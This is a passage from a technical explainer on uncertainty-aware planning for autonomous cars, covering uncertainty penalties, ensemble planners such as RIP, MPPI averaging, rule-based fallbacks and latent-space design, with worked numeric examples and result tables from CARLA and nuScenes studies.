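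Suppose each step adds a variance of 0.04 square metres to a car's predicted position along the road. After ten steps the standard deviation is 0.63 metres. With a margin of two standard deviations at each end, a 4.5-metre car occupies about 7 metres of road. The car therefore takes up more room the further ahead the model predicts, and the policy learns to leave larger gaps without a separate uncertainty penalty.

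Park compared policies with and without this enlargement in four CARLA scenarios.

| Scenario | Collisions without enlargement | Collisions with enlargement |
|---|---|---|
| Following a lane with static obstacles | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| Following a lane in traffic | 8.4% | 5.8% |
| Changing lanes in traffic | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Overtaking parked cars in traffic | 21.6% | 18.3% |

Collisions fell in every scenario, and more cars reached their goal, so the enlargement didn't reduce collisions simply by making the policy stop. Each figure is the best its method achieved during training, so all of them are probably too favourable. The proportional improvement was smallest in the hardest scenario, overtaking parked cars, where collisions fell by about 15%.

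The noise $Q$ represents assumed errors in sensing, control and prediction. It does not increase when a scene is unlike the training data, so the tractor with the wide load would get no extra margin for being unfamiliar. A builder would need a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty to make the margin grow in such scenes.

### What later work kept

Both the penalty and the rollout limit remain in use. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists uncertainty estimates and shorter rollouts as common responses to model error. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes three general methods based on them. MBPO uses imagined rollouts only until predictions become unreliable, MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward, and MOReL ends a rollout when it leaves the recorded data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* writes the penalized reward as $r-\lambda u$,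 where $u$ usually measures epistemic uncertainty. This is MPUR's objective with rewards instead of costs.

Shortening a rollout and penalizing it have different effects. If a rollout stops at an uncertain state, the policy receives no more imagined data from there, but it may still get credit for reaching the state if the value network assigns it a high value. When training uses only fixed recordings, no new trials can correct that value as they could in a simulator, so there is reason to use both methods. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (2026), which trains cooperating automated vehicles to drive among human drivers, combines a reward penalty based on ensemble disagreement with uncertainty-based truncation. *IPD* (2026), a general method for offline learning, instead discards imagined trajectories with too much disagreement before training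 the policy.

These recent methods have changed the uncertainty estimator more than the objective, using ensembles where MPUR used dropout. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) compared the two estimators directly on simulated legged robots, and applied truncation to the training of the world model itself. The model predicts at least four steps and stops once its uncertainty reaches a threshold. It learns only from the steps before the cut. The rollouts become longer as the model improves.

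With an ensemble, this method needed 72% less rollout computation than training with a fixed length of 32 steps, and its normalized error over 160 steps was smaller (0.389 compared with 0.429). Training with a fixed length of 8 steps needed almost as little computation and was more accurate over 32 steps, but its error over 160 steps was 0.458. With dropout, the method worked as intended only when 80% of the units were switched off. At rates of 10% and 40%, most rollouts stayed at the minimum of four steps. MPUR used a rate of 10%, but for a penalty rather than a cut-off.

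Some evidence comes from outside simulation. According to Zymla and colleagues, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) reports that a policy trained offline can outperform the policy that collected its data on real robots. They add that the released code covers only online training and that the dataset is not available, which makes the result hard to reproduce. The result also comes from legged robots, which don't have to predict whether another driver will yield.

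*InDRiVE* (2025), by contrast, rewards a car in the CARLA simulator for reaching states where several small networks disagree about the next latent code. This makes sense in simulation, where crashes are harmless and the new data improve the model. The same reward would be dangerous for a policy trained on fixed recordings, because it would lead the policy toward the model's errors with no new data to correct them.

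### Recognizing a badly chosen weight

Suppose a builder trains four policies with different weights and tests each in a simulator that is independent of the world model. The recorded drivers earn a return of 40.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Imagined return | Simulated return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 70 | 55 |
| 1 | 60 | 58 |
| 10 | 42 | 41 |

When the weight is too low, the imagined return is high but the simulated return is poor, as in the first row. This happened with MPUR's unpenalized policy. Zymla and colleagues found that an uncertainty penalty closed the gap between imagined and simulated results in their robot tasks. The weight with the smallest gap isn't necessarily the best, though. In the example, the gap is smallest at $\lambda=10$, but the policy with $\lambda=1$ earns a much higher simulated return.

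When the penalty's weight is too high, the policy copies the recorded drivers, with a return close to theirs and actions close to those of a cloned policy. A builder can check for this by changing the reward, for example by rewarding a larger following distance, and retraining. If the driving hardly changes, the penalty is outweighing the reward. Slow driving is a less reliable sign, because in MPUR it came from the driving cost.

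MPUR doesn't penalize below-average uncertainty, so the policy may choose any action whose result is familiar enough to the model, which makes it less likely to copy the human drivers. The reported uncertainty of 0.4 is consistent with this. If that figure uses the normalized scale, and uncertainty on the training data is roughly normally distributed, recorded driving would also average about 0.4. The policy would then have stayed in situations about as familiar as those of the human drivers without having to reproduce their trajectories.

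The simulated return is the most useful guide for choosing the weight, but measuring it requires tests outside the world model. CAP gets such feedback from real violations during training, but a policy learning from fixed recordings never experiences any. A builder who uses a simulator instead needs separate scenes for the final test, because the weight that does best on one set of scenes may have done so partly by chance.

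## Choosing a trajectory when the models disagree

Careful training makes unfamiliar situations rarer, but a car on a public road will encounter some. The models in its ensemble may then rate the same plan very differently, and the planner still has to choose an action within about a tenth of a second. Its choice depends on how it combines the models' ratings.

### Scoring a plan by how an expert would drive

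*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* introduced a method called robust imitative planning (RIP) in 2020. Each model in its ensemble estimates how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given trajectory in the present scene. A trajectory $y$ is a sequence of positions $s_1,\dots,s_T$, and model $k$ scores it by multiplying one normal distribution per step:

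$$q_k(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal N\big(s_t;\ \mu_k(y_{<t},x),\ \Sigma_k(y_{<t},x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is what the car observes and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the trajectory before step $t$. Each normal distribution has only one peak but depends on the positions already chosen. A plan that starts to the left or right of an obstacle can therefore score well for continuing on that side.

Training adjusts each model so that the recorded expert trajectories score highly. The models start from different random weights and train on different resampled versions of the data. A navigation system supplies a goal $\mathcal G$, and a term $\log p(\mathcal G\mid y)$ rewards trajectories that end close to it. The planner then uses one of two rules:

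$$y_{\text{worst}}=\arg\max_y\Big[\min_k \log q_k(y\mid x)+\log p(\mathcal G\mid y)\Big],$$

$$y_{\text{average}}=\arg\max_y\Big[\tfrac1K\sum_k \log q_k(y\mid x)+\log p(\mathcal G\mid y)\Big].$$

To find the best trajectory, the planner starts with one and repeatedly shifts its positions in the direction that raises the score. The researchers also tried choosing from a fixed library of 64 typical expert trajectories. This was 20 times faster and worked equally well in familiar scenes, but noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones, where the road may require a path that isn't in the library.

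RIP is imitation learning with a planner added. It has no reward for progress, no collision penalty and no explicit forecast of other vehicles, so it cannot optimize for driving better than its experts. A low score for a trajectory means only that experts would be unlikely to drive that way. If the recorded drivers rarely had to make an emergency stop, every model may give an emergency stop a low score, even when it is the right action.

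### Three plans and three models

Suppose a car trained in a town without roundabouts arrives at a roundabout. Its three models assign the following log-scores to three plans that end equally close to the goal. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the central island | −1 | −2 | −9 | −4 | −9 |
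| Turn into oncoming traffic | −8 | −1 | −12 | −7 | −12 |
| Follow the curve | −4 | −6 | −5 | −5 | −6 |

A planner with only model 1 would drive over the island, and one with only model 2 would turn into oncoming traffic. The worst-case rule selects the curve, because no model gives it a very bad score. The averaging rule selects the path over the island, because the good scores from models 1 and 2 outweigh the bad score from model 3.

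Averaging logarithms is nevertheless more cautious than averaging likelihoods. The likelihoods for the island are about 0.37, 0.14 and 0.0001, and their mean is 18 times that for the curve. When the logarithms are averaged, the island leads by only one point. If model 3 had given it −13 instead of −9, its average would have been −5.3, and the averaging rule would also have selected the curve. One sufficiently low score can therefore rule out a plan under either rule, which may explain why the two often perform similarly.

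As with the worst-case limit on collision probability, a single poor model can make the worst-case rule give up good plans.

### Tests on unfamiliar roads

The researchers built CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks in the CARLA simulator, to test RIP. The planners learned from CARLA's rule-based autopilot in a single town, then drove on kinds of road that this town lacks, including hills, roundabouts and turns at unusual angles. An attempt succeeded if the car reached its destination without a collision or a traffic violation. The table shows the success rates in percent. The single-model planner uses one expert model of the same kind as RIP's. The "highest score" planner is an optimistic comparison that rates each plan by the highest score any of the models gives it.

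| Planner | Abnormal turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74 ± 11 | 47 ± 15 | 70 ± 11 | 20 ± 9 |
| Highest score | 69 ± 9 | 51 ± 21 | 75 ± 0 | 6 ± 10 |
| Average score (RIP) | 84 ± 14 | 65 ± 23 | 97.5 ± 8 | 38 ± 6 |
| Lowest score (RIP) | 87 ± 14 | 63 ± 5 | 87.5 ± 13 | 42 ± 6 |

Both versions of RIP beat the single model on every kind of road. The ensemble alone doesn't explain this, since the optimistic planner also uses one and did worse than the single model on roundabouts. The worst-case version of RIP did slightly better than the averaging version on turns and roundabouts, but slightly worse in the busy town and 10 points worse on hills.

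The paper calls the spreads standard errors, but they match standard deviations between trials. On hills, averaging succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts. If each of the ten trials covered all four hills, nine trials scored 100% and one scored 75%, which gives the paper's value of 7.9 as the standard deviation. The true standard errors would then be about a third as large. On this reading, the worst-case rule leads the single model by about six standard errors on roundabouts and two on abnormal turns. On hills, averaging leads the single model by six to seven standard errors and leads the worst-case rule by about two.

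A bigger limitation is that CARNOVEL has only five roundabouts. The worst-case planner's 42% success rate varied so little between trials that it must typically have succeeded on two of the five, compared with one for the single model. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show how often the planner would succeed on roundabouts in general.

The infraction rates are harder to interpret because the paper gives them in inconsistent units. The table lists 0.26 for averaging on hills under the heading "×1e-3" per kilometre, which would be one infraction in about 3,800 kilometres, but the text gives the same result as 0.26 per kilometre. The text is almost certainly right. On abnormal turns, the worst-case planner drove about 7 kilometres in total and has a rate of 4.91. In thousandths per kilometre, this would be 0.03 infractions in the whole test, but a nonzero rate requires at least one. The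 rates also show that fewer failed trips don't always mean fewer violations. On abnormal turns, averaging had more successes than the single model but also more infractions per kilometre (7.86 compared with 5.56).

RIP also did better in an open-loop test on real recordings from Boston. The worst-case rule's plans were 3.29 metres from the human driver's path on average, compared with 3.64 metres for the single model. Even the optimistic planner did slightly better than the single model, at 3.53 metres, so this test hardly showed the danger of optimism seen on the roundabouts.

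Unfamiliar conditions remain a problem for newer systems. *Fail2Drive* (2026) tested seven driving models in CARLA, including camera-based, language-based and lidar-based systems, on ordinary scenarios and altered versions of them. It found that the models failed to adapt even to small changes.

### Sampling drivers and averaging actions

RIP judges a trajectory without predicting how other drivers will respond to it. UMBRELLA, by Diehl and colleagues, makes this prediction and adds a reward. The planner draws a latent code for the other drivers' behaviour, such as a van that yields or one that keeps going, and an ensemble of world models predicts the result of each candidate plan. It then combines the candidates by a method called model-predictive path integral control (MPPI):

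$$a=\frac{\sum_n e^{\kappa R_n}\,a_n}{\sum_n e^{\kappa R_n}} .$$

Here $a_n$ is the action in candidate $n$, $R_n$ is its predicted return, and $\kappa$ controls how strongly the average favors candidates with high predicted returns. At $\kappa=0$ the result is the plain average of the candidate actions, and at very large $\kappa$ it is close to the action with the highest predicted return.

The exponential weights can make a planner favor risky plans if it tests each candidate against only one possible future. Suppose a bold merge has a return of 10 if the van yields and −10 if it does not, while a patient merge has a return of 6 either way. The two futures are equally likely, so the mean returns are 0 and 6. But if the planner tries each merge once in each future and weights the four rollouts with $\kappa=1$, the bold merge receives 96% of the total weight, almost all of it from the rollout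 in which the van yields. To avoid this, a planner has to combine each plan's returns across the possible futures before it compares plans.

A pessimistic variant of UMBRELLA judges plans by their less favourable predicted futures. This guards against bad outcomes in traffic, whereas RIP's worst-case rule guards against errors in the models. A planner can use either precaution without the other. Li and colleagues, for example, use the worst quarter of outcomes within each value network but average across the networks. Their planner therefore allows for unfavourable traffic, while a single network with low estimates has only limited influence on its choice.

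UMBRELLA achieved the motorway and intersection results given earlier with an ensemble of two models, which is too few to detect errors well. If each model independently misses a given danger half the time, two models both miss it in 25% of cases, while five all miss it in about 3%. The planner also did not run in real time. Diehl and colleagues continued this work in 2023 with *Uncertainty-Aware Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving*.

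### When two good plans average to a bad one

MPPI can fail even when every prediction is correct. Suppose a stationary car blocks the lane and there is room to pass on both sides. One candidate steers by +0.3 and another by −0.3, each with a return of 10, while driving straight on has a return of −100. The two swerves receive equal weight and the straight plan receives practically none. The weighted average is

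$$\tfrac12(+0.3)+\tfrac12(-0.3)=0,$$

so the car drives straight at the obstacle.

A larger $\kappa$ helps only if one swerve has a higher return than the other. If their returns are 10 and 9, the average is 0.14 at $\kappa=1$, which may still be too little to clear the obstacle, and 0.30 at $\kappa=5$. Averaging can cause the same problem with speed, when accelerating ahead of the van and dropping back behind it are both safe but their average keeps the car alongside it.

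UMBRELLA generates its candidates by adding noise to a single manoeuvre from the cloned policy, so they seldom lie on both sides of an obstacle. Averaging them is therefore less likely to produce a path into the obstacle, but the search may also miss the better side. A builder who wants a wider search can group the candidates by manoeuvre, choose the best group and average only within it. Another safeguard is to roll out the averaged plan in the world model before the car executes it, because that plan was not among the original rollouts. RIP avoids the problem because it selects a complete trajectory, and a trajectory that runs between two good ones toward the obstacle scores badly.

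### Planning with uncertain perception

The models in an ensemble can also agree because they all lack the same information. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* points out that an ensemble trained to predict the next observation may show no disagreement about a vehicle that the car cannot see. If a van hides a motorcycle, all the models may correctly predict that the van will keep moving, but their agreement gives no warning of the motorcycle.

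*SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates uncertainty in the car's view of the road. Its network builds an overhead map from camera images and assigns each pixel of the map to a class such as road or kerb. For every class, it outputs a mean score and a standard deviation, which grows where distance, weather or an obstruction makes the image unclear. The method draws several sets of scores from these distributions, converts each set to probabilities and averages them. For each pixel, the probabilities of the drivable classes add up to $p$, the probability that the car can drive there.

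The method then calculates a safety score

$$S=p(1-H)+0.5H,\qquad H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1 and reaches 1 when $p$ is 0.5. A pixel with $p=0.99$ gets a safety score of 0.95, one with $p=0.9$ gets 0.71, and one with $p=0.7$ gets 0.52. A planning network proposes several trajectories, and each one's score is the lowest safety score along its path. A trajectory that is 99% certain everywhere except for one patch at 70% therefore scores 0.52 and ranks below one that is 90% certain throughout, which scores 0.71, even though the first has a much higher average score. The method discards any trajectory that crosses pixels classified as non-drivable.

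Ranking paths by their lowest $S$ gives the same order as ranking them by their lowest $p$, because $S$ depends only on $p$ and always rises with it. The entropy term does change how strongly the map influences the final choice when the planner combines the map with its own preferences. The estimated uncertainty has its main effect earlier, when averaging over widely varying scores moves $p$ closer to 0.5.

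The researchers tested the method on NAVSIM, a benchmark of real recordings in which other road users do not react to the car. On its difficult and safety-critical scenes, the driving score rose in several steps:

| Version | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Camera-based planner alone | 59.70 |
| With the road map | 66.55 |
| With the road map and uncertainty | 69.19 |
| With a training term for lane-keeping as well | 69.74 |

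Most of the gain came from the map itself, and uncertainty added 2.6 points. The full system beat DiffusionDrive, which supplied its planning network and also uses lidar, by 3.5 points on these scenes but only 0.3 on the complete test set. This fits the idea that uncertainty matters most where perception is difficult. But the estimate covers only aleatoric uncertainty, so the network may label an unfamiliar object as road with high confidence. Ryu and colleagues leave uncertainty in the model itself to future work.

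A planner also needs realistic probabilities for what other road users will do, and a predictor with smaller errors doesn't necessarily provide them. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) compared two trajectory predictors, HAICU and Trajectron++, with the same planner on nuPlan. HAICU accounts for uncertainty about an object's class, such as whether it is a car or a pedestrian. Its predicted positions were less accurate than those of Trajectron++, but its probabilities were better, and it achieved the best closed-loop score over long horizons. Trajectron++ sometimes missed a plausible manoeuvre, such as a right turn by a vehicle behind. Because the planner uses the predicted spread as well as the mean, it then kept clear of the wrong area.

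*UnsDrive* (2026) applies a similar approach to mining sites, where roads have few markings and unknown objects are common. Its scorer takes uncertainty into account when selecting one of several candidate trajectories. The full system reduced the open-loop collision rate by nearly 75% compared with its baseline, but the scorer accounts for only part of that reduction because the system also has two changes to how it represents and learns the scene.

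### Recognizing that no plan is good enough

Every rule described so far returns the best available plan, even if all the plans are bad. A planner therefore needs a separate test for when to reject its own choice. RIP uses the variance of the chosen plan's log-scores across the models:

$$u(y)=\operatorname{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y\mid x)\big].$$

In the roundabout example, the plan over the island has a variance of 12.7 and the curve has 0.67, so a threshold of 5 would reject the first and accept the second. But a plan with a score of −20 from every model would have zero variance and pass, so a builder should also set a minimum score.

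The researchers tested whether this variance could warn of a crash. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and recorded the uncertainty four seconds earlier. They found that RIP's variance was useful for detecting the coming crash, but the single model's likelihood was not. The sample is small for evaluating a safety alarm, because even a detector that caught all 50 crashes could miss up to about 6% of such cases, at 95% confidence.

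### Falling back on a rule-based planner

After a planner rejects its own plan, it can switch to a simpler one based on hand-written rules. These rules do not depend on how common a scene was in the training data, and they can outperform learned policies in dangerous situations. *LaWanle* cites a benchmark with 28 kinds of safety-critical events in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%.

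Zhou and colleagues use the value networks described earlier to control such a switch, and call the method uncertainty-bound reinforcement learning. Their fallback generates seven smooth trajectories ten times a second, predicts other vehicles with a simple model such as constant speed in a straight line, and removes every trajectory that would lead to a collision. It then chooses the remaining trajectory that best balances comfort and progress. If none remains, the car brakes to a stop.

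Each of the ten value networks estimates the value of taking a given action now and following the fallback from then on. If these estimates were exact, a car that left the fallback only when another action had a higher value would do at least as well overall as one that always followed it. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a guarantee, but it depends on the networks' accuracy, and all ten can make the same error.

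They tested the method on left turns at a simulated junction without traffic lights, with 1,000 attempts for each measurement. An attempt failed if the car crashed or stood still for about five seconds. The success rate rose from 67.2% early in training to 94.8% as the car gained experience and relied more on the learned policy. Without the fallback, the learned policy did worse than the rule-based planner for roughly the first 120,000 training steps.

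Zhou and colleagues also varied the share of networks that had to favour the learned action before the car would use it. Raising this threshold above 40% lowered the success rate because the car used good learned actions less often, and at 100% it always used the fallback. The reward was 1 for completing the turn and 0 for either crashing or getting stuck, so it did not favour standing still over crashing. The published success rate also counts both outcomes as failures. A builder would need to penalize crashes separately before using the networks' value estimates to decide when a fallback is safer.

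In one example, the car was using the learned policy, and 0.2 seconds later the policy proposed an action in a situation for which there were no training data. The variance between the networks had almost quadrupled, so the fallback took over and braked almost to a standstill. After another 0.4 seconds, the learned policy took over again and completed the turn. Such frequent switching can make driving jerky, so each new trajectory starts from the position, speed and acceleration of the previous one.

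*ExecDiffuser* (2026) measures the benefit of a fallback in a stronger planner, which generates its candidate trajectories by diffusion. When necessary, the planner switches to a minimum-risk manoeuvre, a fixed procedure for bringing the car into a safer state. The fallback raised the collision score from 99.73 to 100 and the overall score in reacting traffic from 86.84 to 87.11. The gains are small because the planner seldom caused collisions even without it.

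In the same paper, with equally accurate forecasts of other vehicles, accounting for the forecasts' uncertainty reduced the rate of wrongly accepted plans from 3.5% to 2.7% but raised the rate of wrongly rejected plans from 3.4% to 4.0%. The total hardly changed, but the planner made fewer dangerous errors and more cautious ones. This trade is worthwhile if the fallback is safe and doesn't disrupt traffic.

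### Slowing down or handing over

A car can also slow down or ask a person to drive, but both take much longer than switching planners. The table gives approximate values for a car at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour).

| Response | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to another planner at 10 cycles per second | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| Emergency stop at 8 m/s² | 2.5 s | 25 m |
| Gentle stop at 2 m/s² | 10 s | 100 m |
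| Wait for a human driver to react | 4 s | 80 m |

The four-second window for a human comes from the RIP crash test and is based on studies of how quickly drivers react to unexpected events. Those studies concern people who are already driving, and someone who is reading or asleep may need considerably longer. After reacting, the driver must still carry out a manoeuvre. An emergency stop that begins after four seconds ends 105 metres from where the alarm went off. Handover therefore suits problems that the planner detects well in advance, such as unfamiliar roadworks, but not a van that suddenly closes the gap.

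Slowing down is useful even if the car doesn't stop. One second of braking at 4 m/s² reduces the speed from 20 to 16 m/s and the distance needed for a later emergency stop from 25 to 16 metres. It also gives the planner more time to observe the scene. On a motorway, however, slowing sharply can cause a rear-end collision, and once a merging car is partly in the new lane, stopping there may be more dangerous than completing the merge. The right response therefore depends on both the manoeuvre and the uncertainty. A planner can also combine responses, for example by letting the fallback drive and reducing speed while it waits for the human to respond.

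RIP's adaptive variant, AdaRIP, hands control to an expert when the variance of the chosen plan exceeds a threshold, then records the demonstration and updates its models. The researchers set the threshold on validation data so that it would miss no more than a chosen share of dangerous cases. On the CARNOVEL tasks where RIP had done worst, the success rate rose with the number of demonstrations.

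The expert in these tests was CARLA's autopilot, which responds instantly, so the tests don't show whether a human could take over in time. The researchers also warn that AdaRIP may need many demonstrations and can forget earlier skills as it learns new ones. A car that learns a difficult roundabout might drive worse at an ordinary junction, and the old threshold may no longer suit the updated models. To avoid changing the models while a car is on the road, a builder can collect the demonstrations, retrain offline and test the new version before any car uses it.

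## Deciding what the latent space represents

A latent-space planner chooses its trajectory using latent codes, so the builder has to decide what the codes represent and which of them the planner may change.

### Scenes, other drivers and manoeuvres

A scene code summarizes the car's surroundings, for example that a van is 12 metres ahead and a lorry is close behind. The current code comes from the sensors. The planner can influence later codes only by choosing actions, whose effects the dynamics model predicts. If the planner adjusted a future code directly, it could select the code for an empty road even if no action leads there.

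A behaviour code, like those in UMBRELLA and MPUR, represents what the observations leave open, such as whether the van will yield. The planner must predict how likely each value is, not choose the value it prefers. If $R(a,z)$ is the return of plan $a$ when other drivers behave according to $z$, the planner should solve

$$\max_a\ \mathbb E_{z\sim p(z\mid s)}\big[R(a,z)\big]\qquad\text{and not}\qquad \max_{a,\,z}\ R(a,z).$$

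Maximizing over both $a$ and $z$ amounts to assuming that other drivers will cooperate. In an earlier example, a bold merge had a return of 10 if the van yields and −10 if it does not, while a patient merge had a return of 6 either way. If the van yields only 1% of the time, the bold merge has an expected return of −9.8. The planner still selects it, because it also selects the $z$ in which the van yields and so predicts a return of 10. Searching for the worst plausible $z$ is legitimate because it tests the plan against an uncooperative driver. The car can also make yielding more likely, for instance by indicating early, but the planner still has to take the resulting probability from the model.

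A manoeuvre code represents the car's own actions over a period of time, such as a gentle lane change to the left. The planner can vary this code freely because the car controls its own movement, but it must still predict how other traffic will respond.

Some models combine these roles. According to Zeng and Dong, a system called GenAD represents the future motion of the car and of other road users in one shared latent space. Sampling from such a space is harmless, but optimizing a code for the car's benefit could also change the predicted motion of other vehicles so that they move out of its way. The planner therefore needs a separate part of the code that controls only the car.

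### The recurrent state-space model

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced the recurrent state-space model, a widely used design for scene codes. It divides the code into a deterministic memory $h_t$ and a random part $z_t$:

$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad z_t\sim p(z_t\mid h_t).$$

When the car has a new observation $o_t$, an encoder $q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)$ supplies the random part, $z_t$. A rollout has no observations, so the model draws $z_t$ from its own prediction $p$.

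The memory part of the latent state keeps facts that the sensors no longer show, such as a motorcycle hidden behind a van. A model with only a random part has to carry this fact through a new draw at every step. If each draw has a 95% chance of preserving it, only 36% of rollouts still contain the motorcycle after 20 steps. The random part allows for different futures, such as the van yielding or continuing. Without it, the model predicts a single future, and according to Hafner and colleagues, this makes the model's errors easier for a planner to exploit. In their control tasks, planning worked well only with both parts.

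Apart from constants, training minimizes

$$\sum_t\Big[\tfrac12\|o_t-\hat o_t\|^2+\tfrac12(r_t-\hat r_t)^2+D_{KL}\big(q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\big)\Big].$$

The first two terms are the errors in the reconstructed image and the predicted reward. The last, called the KL term, measures how far the observation moves the code from what the model predicted. For example, if the model predicts a value of 12 with a standard deviation of 1, and the encoder outputs 10 with the same standard deviation, the KL term is $2^2/2=2$. Training can reduce this term either by improving the predictions or by leaving details that are hard to predict out of the code.

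The model predicts rewards directly from the codes, so the planner doesn't use the image decoder. A sharp reconstruction therefore shows that the code contains the visible details, but not that the predicted reward depends on them.

### Learning a space of manoeuvres

A variational autoencoder (VAE) can turn recorded driving into a space of manoeuvre codes. Its encoder reads a short sequence $\tau$ of states and actions and outputs a distribution for a code $z$. Its decoder $\pi$ then tries to reproduce the actions from $z$ and the current state. Training minimizes

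$$-\sum_{t=0}^{c-1}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t,z)+\beta\,D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z\mid s_0)\big),$$

where $c$ is the length of the sequence. The first term rewards accurate reproduction. The second keeps the codes close to a distribution $p$ that depends only on the starting state, so that new codes drawn from $p$ also tend to decode into plausible manoeuvres. The planner doesn't need the encoder while driving. It chooses a code, and the decoder converts it into steering and acceleration.

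Because most recorded driving consists of going straight or standing still, the encoder may give nearly the same code to every manoeuvre while the decoder predicts the action from the state, a failure known as posterior collapse. *Boosting Offline Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Hierarchical Latent Skills* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a method called HsO-VP. The method is based on the idea that a driver first decides, for example, to turn right, and then decides how sharply. One branch of the encoder selects one of six options. Each option has its own small network, which outputs continuous numbers for the variations within that option.

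An expert planner generated the training data by driving for ten hours in the CARLA simulator. The researchers grouped the one-second action sequences into six clusters and removed near-duplicates, which left about half the data. At this stage they removed other vehicles from the scenes so that random traffic would not affect the skill codes. They then labelled each recorded second with its code and total reward. A standard offline reinforcement learning algorithm, IQL, used this data to learn which code to choose with the other vehicles present. A one-minute drive involved 60 decisions instead of 600, which made it easier to connect a decision with its later consequences.

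| Planner | Driving score, training town | Driving score, new town |
|---|---|---|
| IQL, choosing an action at every step | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| OPAL, skills from an ordinary VAE | 72.1 | 74.3 |
| IRIS, choosing intermediate target states | 72.8 | 76.4 |
| HsO-VP | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Skills from an ordinary VAE improved on IQL by only about one point, so most of HsO-VP's advantage comes from how it structures the codes. Rewards were also essential, since a version that imitated the expert's choice of skills instead of using reinforcement learning did worse than ordinary offline reinforcement learning. Scores are higher in the new town because its roads are simpler.

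The policy chooses a new skill only once a second, so a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 20 metres between choices. The decoder receives the current state at every step and can adjust the actions, but only within the chosen skill.

### Manoeuvres missing from the skill space

Li, Nie and colleagues illustrate options for turning right, stopping, accelerating, turning left and going straight, but not for an emergency swerve. Their driving scores do not measure emergency manoeuvres separately. If an expert has to swerve once in 100 hours on average, ten hours of recordings have about a 10% chance of including a swerve. If they do include one, the decoder may still reproduce it as a gentle turn, because a single example hardly affects the training loss.

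The same restriction also helps the planner, because a space of learned skills excludes nearly all the action sequences that jerk the car back and forth. With only three levels of steering and three of acceleration, ten steps allow about 3.5 billion sequences, and most of them are of this kind. To keep this benefit and still cover emergencies, a builder can add emergency manoeuvres from a simulator or test track to the training data, or offer hard braking and swerving as separate options outside the latent space.

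### How a code can lose a pedestrian

A reconstruction loss adds up errors over pixels, so an object's influence on the loss depends on its size in the image, not on the danger of hitting it. In a 512 by 320 pixel frame from a camera with a 90-degree horizontal field of view, a pedestrian who is 1.7 metres tall, 0.5 metres wide and 50 metres away appears about 8.7 pixels tall and 2.6 pixels wide. The pedestrian covers about 22 of the frame's 163,840 pixels, or 0.014%.

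Suppose the decoder draws road in place of the pedestrian's 22 pixels and is wrong by 0.5 in each of the three colour channels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The squared errors add up to $22\times3\times0.5^2=16.5$. A roadside hedge of 60 by 40 pixels that is wrong by 0.1 in each channel contributes $2400\times3\times0.1^2=72$. Drawing the hedge correctly therefore reduces the total error over four times as much as drawing the pedestrian correctly.

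The KL term can even make the total loss lower when the model leaves the pedestrian out. Hafner and colleagues use images of 64 by 64 pixels, in which the same pedestrian would cover about a third of one pixel. Leaving the pedestrian out then adds only about 0.045 per frame to the loss. If the model predicted a pedestrian with a probability of 1%, including one adds $-\ln 0.01=4.6$ to the KL term. The memory can carry the pedestrian forward, so this increase occurs only once, but including the pedestrian lowers the total loss only after about 100 frames.

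At 10 metres the pedestrian covers almost nine pixels, and encoding the pedestrian lowers the total loss within two frames. But a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs 12 metres to stop, even when braking at 8 m/s². The reward term in the loss could make the model encode pedestrians earlier, but only if the training data contain enough cases in which a distant pedestrian affected the reward.

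### Giving small objects more weight

One remedy is to train the codes so that a decoder can draw a bird's-eye map from them. On a map with 0.25-metre square cells, a pedestrian takes up about four cells at any distance, whereas in a camera image the same person covers 100 times as many pixels at 5 metres as at 50. But four cells are only 0.01% of a map of 200 by 200 cells, so the builder also has to weight pedestrians more heavily in the loss.

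*DriveFuture* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes such a map loss to stop the codes from keeping only what helps to reproduce recorded trajectories. Its main experiments vary other parts of the system, so they don't show how much the map contributes.

Another remedy is to mask irrelevant content such as buildings and sky, which leaves more of the code's capacity for road users. Zeng and Dong describe SEM2, which uses semantic masks this way to make driving more robust, but they give no figures for its effect. Masking is dangerous if the mask lets through only known classes, because it may then remove an unfamiliar object such as a mattress lying in the lane.

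More direct evidence supports training codes to represent the relations between road users. In *Relationally Grounded Latent World Models for Autonomous Driving*, Schmidt, Enzweiler and Valada (2026) start from LAW, a planner that learns to predict the codes of the next camera images. For each training scene, they build a scene graph, which lists the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians with their relative directions and distances. A language model converts this list into a vector, and training pulls the average of the scene's codes toward that vector. A distant pedestrian gets an entry just as a nearby lorry does. The car doesn't need the scene graph while driving.

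The researchers tested several versions on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, by comparing each plan with the human driver's path and the recorded positions of other road users.

| Additional training target | Position error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.661 m | 0.456% |
| Free-text description of the scene | 0.670 m | 0.312% |
| Scene graph of the current scene | 0.622 m | 0.217% |
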